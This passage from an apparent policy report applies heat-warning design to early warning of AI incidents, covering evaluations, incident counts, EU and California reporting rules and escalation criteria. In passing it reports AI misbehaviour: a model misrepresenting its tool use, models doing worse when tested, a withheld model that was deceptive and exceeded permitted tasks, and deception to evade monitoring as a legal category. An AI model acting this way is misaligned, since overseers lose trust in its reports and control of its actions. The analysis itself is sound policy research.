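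No single trigger can suit every organisation. If the forecaster raised it until warnings were certain enough for the council, the care home would get no warning on many days when an extra shift was worthwhile, and if the forecaster lowered it to suit the care home, the council would get many warnings too uncertain for it to act on. Agencies can avoid this problem by publishing the probability itself, or by using several warning levels and letting each organisation choose which to act on. England does a version of this with its yellow alerts, which are mainly for people who look after the frail.

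L includes only the loss that the action prevents. If the extra shift would avert half the expected harm, L falls to £15,000 and the care home should wait for a probability of 2%. A care home that is unsure how well heat measures work will therefore also be unsure when to start them.

The rule also helps explain the English survey. People who think a heatwave cannot hurt them are in effect setting L close to zero, so no probability is high enough to justify even a small inconvenience. To change their minds, they would need a better idea of L, not a more accurate forecast. L is small for most 30-year-olds but not for an 85-year-old with heart disease.

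### Treating alerts as a limited budget

The cost–loss rule treats each day separately, so it leaves out any effect that a false alarm in June has on warnings in July. If people do tire of warnings, each one makes later ones less effective. Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to account for this by giving each American county a fixed number of heat alerts per summer and having a computer program learn when to use them.

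They first built a simulator from records for 2006 to 2016. It combined daily heat, the alerts that the National Weather Service had issued, and hospital admissions among people on Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. For each day, the simulator calculates:

expected admissions = λ × (1 − a × τ)

λ is the number of admissions expected without an alert. The decision, a, is 1 if there is an alert and 0 if there is not. τ is the share of admissions that an alert would prevent, and it depends on the heat, the time of year, whether there was an alert the day before, and how many there had been in the previous 14 days. Considine and colleagues left out heat stroke and dehydration, because alerts seem to send more people with those conditions to hospital.

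When the researchers fitted the model, the effectiveness of an alert (τ) fell as recent alerts accumulated, which they interpret as a sign of fatigue. This affects when alerts should be issued. Suppose an alert prevents 2% of a day's admissions, but only 1% if another alert was issued the day before. A county has two alerts left and expects 100, 110 and 105 admissions over the next three days. Alerts on the two worst days would prevent 2.2 + 1.05 = 3.25 admissions. The best plan is to skip the worst day and issue alerts on the first and third days, which would prevent 2 + 2.1 = 4.1.

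The program learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It played through many simulated summers and came to favour decisions that led to fewer admissions. Each summer ran for 152 days from 1 May, and the budget was the number of alerts the Weather Service had issued in that county that year. Considine and colleagues compared several rules in 30 counties. The table gives the median county's result in admissions prevented per 10,000 people on Medicare per summer, compared with the Weather Service's choice of days.

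| Rule for using the same number of alerts | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|
| Best learned policy, limited to very hot days | 0.042 |
| Every day above a threshold set for the county, until the alerts run out | 0.030 |
| The hottest days of the summer, known in advance | 0.022 |
| Days chosen at random | −0.015 |
| The same learning method without the limit to very hot days | −0.063 |
| General thresholds of 100 °F in the north and 105 °F in the south | −0.286 |

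When the program could issue alerts on any day, it did worse than picking days at random, because it used up its alerts too early in the summer. It beat the Weather Service only after the researchers barred alerts on milder days. That version issued its alerts earlier in the season than the Weather Service did, and in shorter streaks.

The gain is tiny. Considine and colleagues estimate that if every county used the best policy, there would be 222 fewer admissions a year nationwide, with an interval from 491 more to 1,131 fewer. In the median county, a simple local threshold achieved about 70% of the improvement, and officials can explain it in one sentence. General thresholds did worst, which further supports setting thresholds locally.

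Officials may be reluctant to trust a program that cannot give its reasons. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a language model to the same heat problem and requires it to write down a rule before each decision. One such rule is to issue an alert above 105 °F if at least three alerts remain. The method performed competitively with ordinary reinforcement learning.

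The whole approach depends on alerts losing force with repetition, and the evidence for this has the same weakness as the German first-day result. Days that follow other alerts tend to come late in a heatwave, when people's bodies are already under strain, so an alert may seem to achieve less because the heat is doing more harm. The size of the budget is not based on fatigue either. It uses the Weather Service's own totals, which makes the comparison fair but does not show how many alerts people will tolerate. Considine and colleagues suggest basing the budget on something a city can count, such as the number of days on which it can afford to open its cooling centres.

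A fixed budget can also run out before a deadly heatwave in September. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes a budget that refills. A program running a simulated electricity grid can raise an alarm to get a human operator's attention. Each alarm uses one unit of the budget, which holds at most three units and recovers at 1.5 units a day while the program raises no alarms. After using all three, the program has to wait 16 hours before it can raise another.

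This protects the operator's attention and still allows a burst of alarms in a crisis, but it would block a fourth alarm in a row however serious the situation was. A health agency would struggle to defend issuing no warning on a lethal day because it had used up its alerts in June. A budget is easier to justify for the lowest warning level than for the highest, because low-level alerts are frequent and each one matters less.

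## Signals that could give advance notice of AI incidents

Heat planners start from one good signal, the weather forecast. AI incidents have no comparable signal, so a warning plan would have to combine several weaker ones. These differ most in how much time they leave for action, so the table sorts them by lead time. This grouping applies the heat model to AI and is not an established classification.

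| Signal | Lead time | Who holds the data | How often new data arrive | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations and planned releases | Weeks or months | Developers, government testing institutes | With each major model, sometimes in between | Shows what a model can do, not who will misuse it or when |
| Threat intelligence and near misses | Days or weeks | Security agencies, AI companies, security firms | Continuously inside each organisation, irregularly in public | Each organisation sees only a part, and much stays private |
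| Abnormal incident rates | None for the first victims, some for later ones | Developers, cloud providers, regulators, public databases | From seconds for automatic monitors to months for databases | Late reports, publicity and growing use distort the counts |
| Confirmed harm | None | Hospitals, courts, regulators, journalists | After an investigation or a news report | Comes too late to be a forecast |

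A plan still needs records of confirmed harm, just as France needed death records to set its heat thresholds. Without similar records for AI, nobody can tell which of the earlier signals deserve attention.

### Capability evaluations and planned releases

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under controlled conditions. Developers run many of these tests, and some governments do too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In one test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

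These tests can give defenders months of notice to find and fix weaknesses, because the most capable models are usually closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards, catch up later. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap held, the large jump in ability AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026 would reach open models between August and November, though AISI cautions that its results do not predict this.

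A planned release is also a signal. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let people download it by 27 July, which left up to 11 days to test the model before its release became irreversible. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study, found that the model performed well below the latest leading models. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice asks some developers to look further ahead and estimate when they might build a model that surpasses the highest risk tier.

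Such estimates go out of date quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times in a year. Two new models then beat the faster trend, and did so well on the longest tasks that the tests could barely measure their ability. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the two models, completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, so a plan that checks only new releases could miss an important change.

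In December 2026, after two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency, responded with a public warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency told organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours. Like a heat warning, this turned a measurement into advice. But a test result doesn't include the days on which the danger should arrive and pass, as a heat forecast does.

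### How well evaluations predict real behaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, is the best recent test of whether evaluations can forecast a model's behaviour after release. The researchers took recent conversations between users and an older model, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a replacement. An automated grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to predict how often the newer model would misbehave after release, and later compared the predictions with real traffic.

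OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that really occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction would be about 7 or 15. The method also correctly predicted whether frequency would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 types of prohibited content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts were correct for seven, about as many as expected by chance.

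The results for GPT-5.4 were weaker. For this model, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real rates, and overall the predictions were no more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more accurate than that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed substantially, which are the ones that matter most for a warning. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. It was 21 times more common than predicted.

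Rare failures are a bigger problem. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, yet it would happen around 100 times in a billion conversations. Access to data is another limit, because only OpenAI has its users' conversations. Outsiders can make rougher predictions from public collections of chats. When OpenAI tried this, its predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, up from 1.75 with its own data.

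Deliberate misuse is harder to predict, and no comparable record of forecasts and outcomes seems to exist for it. AISI tests models on simulated networks with no active defenders, and says its results do not show how models would perform against well-defended systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that test scores alone do not reliably predict real-world behaviour, partly because some models perform worse when they are being tested. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. Alarming test results therefore deserve more weight than reassuring ones when deciding whether to raise or lower a warning.

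In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, gave a broad advance warning that AI could transform cyberattacks within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre did report "a marked rise", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The June warning seems to have been right about the direction, but its accuracy is hard to judge because it didn't predict a number of attacks.

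### Threat intelligence and near misses

Threat intelligence is information about who is preparing attacks and with what tools. It can give days or weeks of notice when one victim's experience is used to warn others. When Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign, for example, quickly sharing the attackers' methods could have helped organisations that had not yet been attacked. Such warning is less likely when attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, because no AI company can see what they are doing.

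Near misses can reveal a weakness before it causes serious harm. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, as Martin reported in September. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. If the first company affected had told the others at once, they could have checked their own tests for the same flaw within days.

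Other industries have made this kind of sharing routine. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and banking, where near misses feed into risk calculations. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They add that developers, cloud providers and the companies that build AI into their products each see different signs of trouble, so the evidence may never be brought together.

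Automatic monitoring does not catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms also leave no trace in a provider's systems. If a fraudster uses a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, the company that made the voice software may learn of it only from the police or a newspaper.

### Incident counts and exposure denominators

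Once incidents have begun, an unusual rise in reports can warn people who have not yet been affected. But reports can rise because a system has become more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists have become more interested in it. Dividing the number of reports by an exposure denominator, a measure of use such as miles driven, helps separate the first two explanations.

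Suppose that incidents involving a chatbot double while its use triples:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 80 | +100% |
| Conversations | 20 million | 60 million | +200% |
| Incidents per million conversations | 2.00 | 1.33 | −33% |

Conversations with the chatbot tripled while reported incidents doubled from 40 to 80, so reported incidents per conversation fell by a third. A trigger that reacts to a doubling of incidents would still have raised the alarm. Better reporting could also explain the rise. If people reported a quarter of all incidents in the first year and half in the second, the true number was 160 in both years, and the rate per conversation fell by two-thirds.

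If the number of recorded cases doubles, all the cases are real and reporting has not changed, a crisis helpline has twice as many people to help, even if each conversation has become safer. A plan should therefore use the rate of cases per conversation to judge whether the product is getting worse, and the count to judge how much help people need.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million of the conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. If these estimates are right, the number of bad conversations grew by two-thirds, while their share of the total fell by about 44%.

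These figures are rough and the totals are probably too high, because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's data to every major chatbot and used failure rates from deliberately challenging conversations. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated only a 59% probability that risk per conversation was falling while use grew. The trend is more trustworthy than the totals, because an error that stays the same from year to year cancels out.

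The approach works worst for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how often they try and victims rarely report failed attempts. Warnings would also be especially useful for these harms.

### From incident reports to six phases

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow a fuller method from disease surveillance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had incomplete and delayed case counts but still had to make decisions, so they placed the epidemic in broad phases. Abraham and colleagues do the same for AI harms, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection that consists mainly of incidents reported in the news. The method has four steps:

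1. **Correct for reporting delay.** Analysts measure how long past incidents took to appear in reports and use this to scale up recent months. If 60% of incidents normally appear within a month and three have appeared so far, the estimate is 3 / 0.6 = 5.
2. **Divide by exposure.** For driverless cars the denominator is miles driven. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, no direct measure of use exists. Abraham and colleagues instead count the "stars" that programmers have given to eight deepfake tools on the software site GitHub, with older stars counting for less.
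3. **Adjust for media attention.** Analysts estimate how many more incidents appear when public interest is high, using Google searches as the measure, and remove that effect.
4. **Let experts choose the phase.** People who know the technology consider the adjusted figures alongside what they know about where and how people use it.

For deepfakes, a single regression handles exposure and media attention together. It resembles the one that epidemiologists use for heat deaths, and in simplified form it is:

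log E(Y) = β₀ + log(exposure) + β₁ × media attention

Y is the monthly number of incidents, β₀ is a constant and β₁ is the strength of the media effect. Analysts assume that incidents double if use doubles, then look for months with more incidents than the equation predicts.

The media adjustment could hide real danger. If a wave of deepfake fraud prompts people to search for "deepfake", removing the effect of those searches also removes part of the wave from the data. In the deepfake data, the estimated media effect was not statistically significant.

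The experts choose from six phases:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody has detected them |
| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents, very few for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A persistently high rate that controls have not reduced |
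| Endemic and mitigated | Continuing incidents, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
| Rare and mitigated | Few incidents, mostly mild, with controls that work |

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check the method, because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and disclose how far their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues analysed 75 incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025. The mean reporting delay was 170 days, but the curve they fitted to the delays implies that half the reports came within about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the average. More than half the months had no recorded incident.

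From 2019 onwards, the monthly counts in the database had almost no relationship with California's collision reports (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match). Shifting the data by up to six months to allow for delay did not produce a significant match either. Abraham and colleagues then used an automatic rule to assign a phase to each month in both records. The phases agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa rescales this agreement so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect:

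kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Incident counts can be misleading. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost zero, but the count in the incident database rose because of the news coverage. A trigger based on the database might have issued a warning while the danger was falling.

The comparison makes the database look a little worse than it is, because California counts every collision, including minor ones, while the database collects newsworthy incidents from a wider area. The weak agreement between them shows that the database is a poor guide to how often the cars crash, but it does not prove that the database misses serious harm.

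Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the rate per mile driven appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

To show what experts could add, Abraham and colleagues read the incident reports themselves, excluded Tesla's human-supervised cars and concentrated on California. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This demonstration is useful but a weak test, because they already knew the industry's history and the turning points reflect changes in how many cars companies put on the road rather than in how dangerous the cars were.

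### Deepfakes

Deepfake incidents have no official record to check counts against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Raw counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted counts shifted to a higher level in March 2022, about a year earlier, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The finding held when they changed several of the model's settings.

That year can't be treated as lead time, because the analysis used data up to 2025 to find a break in 2022. An analyst working in April 2022 would have seen one unusual month and could not have known that 42 more would follow. To measure the real lead time, researchers would have to rerun the method month by month, using only the reports available at each point.

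GitHub stars are also a doubtful denominator, because they measure programmers' interest in a tool. An app that lets millions of people make deepfakes without writing code might add no stars. If use grew faster than the number of stars, some of the apparent rise in risk was due to greater use.

### Why counts should not trigger warnings automatically

Abraham and colleagues reject automatic triggers based on counts because the same count can come from very different levels of danger, as the driverless-car results show. Small numbers make this worse. Changing one cut-off in the automatic rule moved 26 months of the driverless-car record, a fifth of the total, from one endemic phase to another. The rule is also ambiguous, because a low but rising rate meets the conditions for both "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion".

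In one proposed design, a high estimated probability of rapid expansion could prompt a review by people, who would then decide what it meant. Officials decide England's heat alerts in a similar way, but they have a forecast and meet at least weekly during the alert season. A panel on AI incidents would need to meet just as regularly, or convening it would use up what little notice the data provide.

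### Whether anyone can forecast AI incidents

Researchers disagree about whether AI incidents can be forecast or only detected early. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers could test for dangerous capabilities at set intervals to provide "a real-time indicator of catastrophic risk". Sidhu and colleagues say incident forecasting is established in fields such as aviation, epidemiology and cybersecurity, and ask which of those methods could work for AI. Abraham and colleagues are more cautious, and say that no one can calculate exact probabilities of harm from current incident reports.

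Forecasts based on past incidents support the cautious view. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) used the OECD's incident records to project monthly totals for 2030. Its scenarios range from fewer incidents than today to more than 2,500 a month, depending largely on how well governments regulate AI. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues forecast the long-run average of 0.8 incidents for every month of the following year, with an interval that included negative numbers.

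Cybersecurity has more data but similar difficulties. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2025) examines ways to predict how often people will report sightings of particular software weaknesses. A standard forecasting model was unreliable because sightings are rare and come in bursts. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy suggest estimating how quickly a burst will fade once it has started, which is closer to early detection than to forecasting.

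Indicators from inside organisations may give better warning, but not in every organisation. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) tested whether signs of weak control over AI agents preceded incidents by a month. The correlation was about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation, 0.4 for a small one and −0.5 for a large one. A trigger that suited the medium-sized organisation would therefore have given misleading warnings in the large one.

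Part of the disagreement is about what to forecast. OpenAI could predict common misbehaviour fairly well because it had millions of recent conversations and a new model that resembled the old one. Attacks are harder to predict because they are rarer and because attackers, unlike heatwaves, can change their plans in response to a warning. At present, evaluations can at most be used to forecast roughly when a capability needed for an attack will become widely available.

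Even a vague forecast can justify inexpensive precautions. Under the cost–loss rule, installing security fixes early can be worthwhile even when an attack is unlikely. Taking a hospital's computer network offline would require much stronger evidence, such as a near miss at a similar hospital or an increase in attacks that has already begun.

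## Defining warning levels for AI incidents

Laws in Europe and California already list events that AI developers must report, and large developers set thresholds for holding back a dangerous model. Neither provides warning levels like those in a heat action plan. A warning level has conditions for entering and leaving it, and it prompts several organisations to act at once. Most of the existing rules require one company to send one report. These rules are still a good starting point for defining warning levels, because companies already have to watch for the listed events.

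### What developers must report

The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "irreversible" narrows the infrastructure criterion considerably. If attackers used an AI system to shut down a water company's computers for three days and engineers then restored them, the company behind the system could argue that the disruption was reversible.

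The European Commission's *Article 73* contains the current reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and calls the events that must be reported "critical safety incidents".

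| Rule | Event | Report due within |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| EU code, general-purpose models | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
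| | Death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53, frontier models | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a widespread infringement as unlawful conduct that harms, or is likely to harm, people's collective interests across several member states. The words "likely to" could cover harm that has not happened yet, although the reporting duty as a whole concerns serious incidents.

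All these deadlines run from the day the company learns of the incident, which may be long after it began. Article 73 then gives national authorities seven days to take measures. Official action can therefore come 22 days after the company learns of an ordinary serious incident, or 17 days after it learns of a death. In August 2003, heat deaths in France peaked in little more than a week. A 15-day report is useful to an investigator, but a warning plan for anything that spreads in days would need the 24-hour and two-day reports, or a different source of information.

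### Which duties apply in December 2026

Sources give different start dates for the reporting duty in Article 73. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a widely used guide to the law, gives 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, concludes in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that the reporting duty also starts on those later dates.

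The disagreement probably makes little practical difference. Even if Article 73 is formally in force, companies can hardly apply it until the law settles which systems are high-risk. The Commission was also due to publish guidance on the article by August 2025, but Latvijas Banka still lists that guidance as a draft.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could begin enforcing them a year later. Developers don't have to follow the code of practice if they can show another way that they comply with the AI Act, so the code's deadlines bind only the companies that signed it.

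SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records law. The public will get an annual summary without company names, which can inform policy but is too infrequent to serve as a warning. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

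### Where California's 50-casualty figure applies

The text of the act, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
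4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Gomez and colleagues give SB 53's thresholds as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These figures come from the act's definition of catastrophic risk, so they apply only to the second and fourth kinds of incident. Incidents involving stolen weights or loss of control qualify if even one person is injured.

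They also write that stolen weights become reportable after death, injury or property damage. This wording comes from the act's whistleblower rules in section 1107 of the Labor Code, where it helps determine which employees the law protects. AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53* (2025), reproduces these rules in full. The definition that governs company reports leaves out property damage. If thieves used stolen weights to take $100 million from bank accounts and nobody got hurt, the developer would probably have no duty under SB 53 to report the theft of the weights.

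The statute is weaker on this point than the paper suggests, which supports the paper's main complaint that developers can wait for harm before reporting. The paper's example of a gap also holds, though for a different reason than the one it gives. A breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would probably go unreported because psychological harm is not bodily injury, however many people are affected.

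The EU code is stronger than the paper suggests. Its five-day reporting deadline covers the theft of model weights itself, whether by an outsider or by the model, and doesn't mention further harm. But under the code, the AI Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict, and the act defines a serious incident by its harmful outcome. A developer reluctant to report a theft could therefore argue that it need not do so until the theft causes harm. The Commission could close this gap with a one-sentence clarification.

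### Capability thresholds and the model OpenAI held back

Thresholds based on what a model can do apply earlier than incident reports. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. It must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the protections they apply as a result. They must review both before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The EU code similarly uses systemic risk tiers.

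In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and it can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is a little like each hospital choosing the temperature for a red alert. Two companies with equally dangerous models may reach different conclusions, and an outsider cannot combine their results into one warning level.

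In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it had permission to do.

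The case shows that a company will sometimes give up a release date because of test results, before the public comes to any harm. It does not show that capability thresholds work, because the problem was the model's behaviour, not its capabilities. Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree to the decision or act on it. Under SB 53, deception during a test designed to provoke it is not a critical safety incident, and a company does not have to publish a transparency report on a model it never releases. If other developers had models with the same fault, the act gave them no official way to find out.

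Capability thresholds are also limited as triggers because nothing brings the warning level back down. A heatwave ends, but a model that can break into a company network this month will still be able to next month. A plan that went on alert whenever a model crossed a threshold would soon be on alert permanently. These thresholds are better suited to triggering a low-level warning that expires once defenders have had time to prepare.

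### Eight criteria for escalating an incident

Gomez and colleagues designed a scheme for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started with 27 possible criteria drawn from AI laws, incident databases and older fields such as public health, then kept the eight that mattered to the decision, had a precedent elsewhere and seemed workable. An assessor goes through these eight in order.

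| Criterion | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the incident? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Does a legal exemption apply, such as one for military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone take its weights, or did the developer lose control of it? | If so, escalate without waiting for harm |
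| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Severe harm counts towards escalation |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? | Escalate if harm is also severe |
| 7. Irreversibility | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Counts towards escalation |
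| 8. Near miss | Did it expose a failure that others may share? | If so, issue an alert |

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The researchers applied the scheme to ten incidents, asking at each point what evidence was available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the result would change.

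| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; fake news funded by Russian military intelligence; websites that planted Russian propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert | The exposed Moltbook database; an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its code |
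| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The scheme handled sudden, severe events well when AI's role in them was clear. The results for deepfakes and psychological harm are less convincing. The paper attributes both escalations to the severity criterion, but it reports that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining these scores. The two escalations therefore depend on the researchers' judgement that the combined harm was severe. Most people would probably agree, but another team could follow the same written rules and reach a different result.

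The discarded cases also matter for early warning. The ricin plot was excluded because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Requiring confirmation is reasonable for a scheme that summons several governments, but the role of AI is usually uncertain in the first days of an attack, so a warning plan that required proof would often be late. The first criterion excluded the school shooting because AI did not cause the violence. For a heat planner, though, the case is relevant because a warning allegedly reached a company and was not passed on.

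Ten incidents chosen to cover different kinds of risk cannot show how often the scheme would raise a needless alarm in ordinary use. Gomez and colleagues also ran the walkthroughs themselves and acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently.

### Four ways that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues used the walkthroughs to identify four design patterns that cause existing rules to miss incidents. One is requiring confirmed harm when a developer can see a danger only at an early stage. They propose escalating before harm occurs if three conditions are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its result. For example, a developer may know that thieves have its model's weights, but only a hospital or a bank will notice what the thieves do with them.

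Assessing each incident separately can understate the severity of a series. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, while the whole series might score 4 or 5. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by "a single incident" and has no rule for adding related cases together. The EU code lets developers put several similar serious incidents in one report, which reduces paperwork but does not cover cases that are too small to count individually.

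Some thresholds make legal sense but give an engineer nothing to measure. To decide whether a chatbot has breached EU laws that protect fundamental rights, a developer would need to list every relevant obligation, decide what counts as breaking each one, and look for signs of a breach in its own data. That is a lot of legal work for the 15-day deadline. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. Heat planners do the same when they use a temperature as a substitute for expected deaths.

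The last pattern is to treat continuing harm as a series of events, which causes enough problems to need its own solution.

Gomez and colleagues see a chain of dependence behind all four. A trigger works only if people agree on what they are counting, and a definition is useful only if somebody holds the data. Better sharing between AI companies would fill some of the gaps, but it would not have exposed the Russian influence campaigns, which left no trace in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found those campaigns.

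### Harms that have no beginning or end

A standing condition is a continuing harm that affects many people and has no single event that starts or ends it. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI disclosure that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. They also cite an Anthropic study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these conversations had a severe potential for disempowerment, meaning that the chatbot could undermine a person's judgement. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

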